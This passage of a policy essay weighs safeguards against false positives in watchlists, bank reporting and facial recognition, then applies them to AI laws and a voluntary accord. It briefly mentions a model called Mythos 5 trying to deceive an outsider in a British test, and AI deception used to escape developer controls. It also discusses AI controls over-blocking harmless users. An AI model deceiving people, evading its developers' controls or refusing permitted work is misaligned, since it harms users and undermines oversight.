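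The department has said that about 98 percent of applicants have no connection to the terrorist watchlist. Because this figure describes people who complain, most of whom are not on the list, it can't be used to estimate how many people on the list belong there. The process helps applicants who are mistaken for someone on the list because they have a common name. If an applicant is on the list, the screening centre consults the agency that nominated them, so the officials who made the original decision help to review it. Many applicants never learn the result.

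Telling people more about their watchlist status can expose poorly supported listings. After the ruling in Latif v. Holder, the government told seven of the thirteen plaintiffs that they were not on the No Fly List.

A better model is the ombudsperson for the United Nations sanctions list of al-Qaida and Islamic State supporters. The ombudsperson is independent of the governments that propose names, interviews the person seeking removal, and asks governments for their evidence. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every country on the sanctions committee votes to keep the name or one of them sends the case to the Security Council. Most completed petitions have ended in removal. An independent person who can see evidence evidently finds mistakes, though this doesn't mean that most of the list is wrong, because people with good cases are more likely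 to apply. The post was vacant for almost a year from August 2017.

An appeal also helps only people who know there is something to appeal. A bank customer cannot appeal against a suspicious activity report, and a job applicant who fails a secret check may assume that another candidate was better.

### Graded responses

A preventive regime can allow mild measures on weak evidence and require stronger evidence for harsh ones. Britain has tried several versions of this approach in law for terrorism suspects it cannot prosecute.

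From 2005 the British home secretary could put people under "control orders" on reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism. An order could include a curfew, an electronic tag and a forced move to another town. In 2011 Parliament replaced these orders with milder measures that had a two-year limit and no forced moves. It also raised the standard from reasonable suspicion to reasonable belief. Two people under the new measures disappeared, one in December 2012 and the other in November 2013.

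Seven people had also disappeared under control orders, all by 2007, so forced moves did not reliably prevent disappearances. Still, the two disappearances made the milder regime hard to defend. In 2015 Parliament brought forced moves back, but on Anderson's advice it also required the home secretary to think it more likely than not that the person had been involved in terrorism. This was sensible, because a harsher measure should require more evidence. In 2021 Parliament kept the forced moves but lowered the standard to reasonable belief again and extended the time limit to five years, although the independent reviewer, Jonathan Hall, had questioned the need.

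The example shows a weakness in graded responses. After a visible failure, officials want harsher measures and lower standards of evidence, and nothing stops them from getting both. Officials are also tempted to use mild measures on far more people. A law could guard against this by listing each measure with the evidence it requires, so that nobody can change one without debating the other.

### Published error rates

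Agencies that never publish their mistakes have little reason to reduce them. London's Metropolitan Police publish theirs for live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. When the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained early results in 2018, about 98 percent of the alerts had been wrong. In the year to September 2025 the cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which the police counted ten as false:

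10 / 2,077 ≈ 0.5 percent

Publication probably didn't cause most of this improvement, since the software got much better in those years. But it let outsiders see the problem and the progress. It also showed that eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure bias well, but they are enough to justify a larger test.

These figures count only people whom the software mistook for somebody else. They leave out people the police should never have put on the list and wanted people who walked past without an alert. Anyone who publishes an error rate therefore has to state what counts as an error.

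### Feedback to people who report

Banks report too much partly because they rarely learn which reports were useful. Since 2015 Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce has brought large banks together with the police. Investigators can describe a suspect or a method to the banks, which search their records and report what they find. The National Crime Agency says the taskforce has supported more than 950 investigations, which contributed to over 280 arrests and let the authorities seize or freeze £86 million.

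That record is promising, but the agency runs the taskforce, and some of those investigations would have succeeded anyway. The number of needless reports elsewhere in the system, which the taskforce's results do not measure, is a better test of feedback. Feedback can also hurt innocent people. A bank that learns the police are interested in a customer has a reason to close the account, and may never hear that the police have lost interest. The police should therefore also tell banks when an investigation finds nothing.

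### Penalties for needless intervention

Punishing institutions only for the threats they miss gives them an incentive to act on weak evidence. American law makes this worse by protecting banks from lawsuits over the suspicious activity reports they file.

Jayesh Shah, a businessman with interests in Zimbabwe, and his wife sued HSBC in England for more than $300 million after it delayed some of their transfers in 2006 and 2007 while it reported suspicions of money laundering. They said the delays had led the Zimbabwean authorities to seize their investments. In 2010 the Court of Appeal let the case go to trial, where the bank had to prove that it had held those suspicions. It won in 2012 because an employee had honestly suspected money laundering. This is a weak check on banks, because an honest suspicion can still be unreasonable.

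Compensation could change behaviour without being enormous. In the earlier example, a bank that earned $500 a year from a charity and feared a $50 million fine did best to close the account if the chance of the fine was above about 1 in 100,000. Suppose the bank also owed $50,000 to any innocent customer whose account it closed without a proper check. The threshold would become:

$50,500 / ($50,500 + $50,000,000) ≈ 1 in 1,000

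The bank would need a hundred times as much suspicion. The rule is meant to get the bank to do the check, which it could do to avoid the payment.

Penalizing every false positive would be a mistake, because even a careful institution will have many when the threat is rare. The penalty should depend on whether the decision was reasonable given what staff knew at the time. Judging that requires a record of the decision, which is an argument against letting banks keep no record when they decide not to report, as FinCEN's 2025 guidance does. Two-sided penalties, which cover false positives as well as missed threats, remain the least tested of these safeguards, probably because politicians don't want to defend fining a company for being too careful about terrorism.

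### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Officials often object that notice, published figures and outside review would help the people they are trying to stop. If plotters learn that a system looks for one-way tickets bought with cash, they will buy return tickets with a card. A terrorist group could also have several members apply for redress, find out which of them are on the watchlist, and use the others for an attack.

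The objection is strong for detection rules but much weaker for totals, because knowing that 90 percent of flagged travellers are harmless does not help anyone avoid a flag. The redress example is also weaker than it looks for the No Fly List, because anyone can learn whether they are on it by trying to board an aircraft. It is stronger for the wider watchlist, where a listed person may notice nothing.

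Some test results could be dangerous to publish. When news leaked that American airport screeners had missed nearly all the testers' fake weapons and explosives, terrorists could learn that they would probably get through. The leak also led the homeland security secretary to reassign the acting head of the TSA and order new training. No successful bombing followed, but attempts are so rare that this is weak evidence that the leak was safe. An agency could reasonably keep such a result secret for a few months while it fixed the problem, but it should have to show the result to an independent reviewer at once, so that secrecy doesn't also shield its managers from scrutiny.

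### What the AI rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 calculations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

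SB 53 contains versions of some of these safeguards. A company may redact what it publishes to protect security or trade secrets, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This answers the disclosure objection well, though the law does not provide for an outsider to read the full text. Large companies must let employees who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously and must update them every month on the investigation. This is better feedback than most banks get. From January 2027, the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries of incidents.

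However, the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deception that a model uses to escape its developer's controls, but otherwise requires death, injury or a catastrophe. In the British test, Mythos 5 tried to deceive an outsider and hurt nobody, so its attack probably would not have qualified. The state could therefore miss most of the close calls it might learn from.

SB 53 does not require companies to count the harmless users they block or limit what else they do with users' conversations. Companies must provide a way for people to contact them, but do not have to offer blocked users an appeal. The law has no expiry date, although a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

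SB 53 regulates companies and doesn't order them to block or report users. Its fines are also too small to cause much defensive behaviour. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's heaviest duties, whereas TD Bank paid FinCEN $1.3 billion. But any pressure the fines do create favours blocking, because a company can be fined for breaking its own safety framework but not for blocking too much.

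The law has an exception that should have reduced that pressure. It does not count the risk from information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form. But the other source cannot be an AI model, so the risk still counts even if a free, downloadable model gives the same answer. This may encourage companies to keep blocks that no longer stop anyone from getting the information.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its offices. The most useful difference from California's law may be that New York's Department of Financial Services enforces it. Davis Wright Tremaine's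 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the department gets broad power to write rules. The department also supervises banks' money-laundering controls, so it should know what defensive reporting looks like, and it might be able to require developers to report error rates without a new law.

Illinois goes further on independent review. Its law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first to require outside safety audits of advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, says that auditors may have no financial interest in the developer and that a redacted report must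 come out within 30 days. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so a wrongly blocked scientist could not sue under it.

The federal government has only a voluntary agreement with AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as creating no new regulatory requirements. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026).

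The accord originally had no dates, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

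Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its controls audited by the firm that designed them, and give that firm a narrow list of things to check. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does lack these definitions. Even under the Illinois rule, auditors have an ordinary conflict of interest because they want the client to hire them again next year.

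New York and Illinois both modelled their laws largely on California's, so they probably share its omissions:

| Rule | Must companies count false positives? | Limits on other uses of monitoring data? | Appeals for blocked users? | Expiry date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No, only a way to contact the company | No, but yearly advice on definitions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, though the regulator can write rules | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
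| Illinois's audit law | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| White House accord | Not among its four layers | Not among its four layers | Not among its four layers | None, but it is voluntary |

Companies can adopt some of these safeguards themselves. OpenAI already lets banned users appeal, and it could include error rates in the safety reports it plans to start publishing in 2027. In California, a company could also promise in its published framework to measure how many harmless people it blocks, and the state could then fine it for breaking that promise.

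The auditors that the six companies are about to hire could start sooner. Under the accord, they must assess whether the controls work as intended, and a control that mostly stops vaccine researchers presumably does not. An auditor could draw 1,000 blocked biology requests at random and ask specialists how many looked harmless. At ten minutes each, that would take about 170 hours, or roughly a month for one person. The specialists could identify students asking about their homework, though they could not determine what an expert with a plausible story intended. Because they would be reading strangers' conversations, the company should remove names first.
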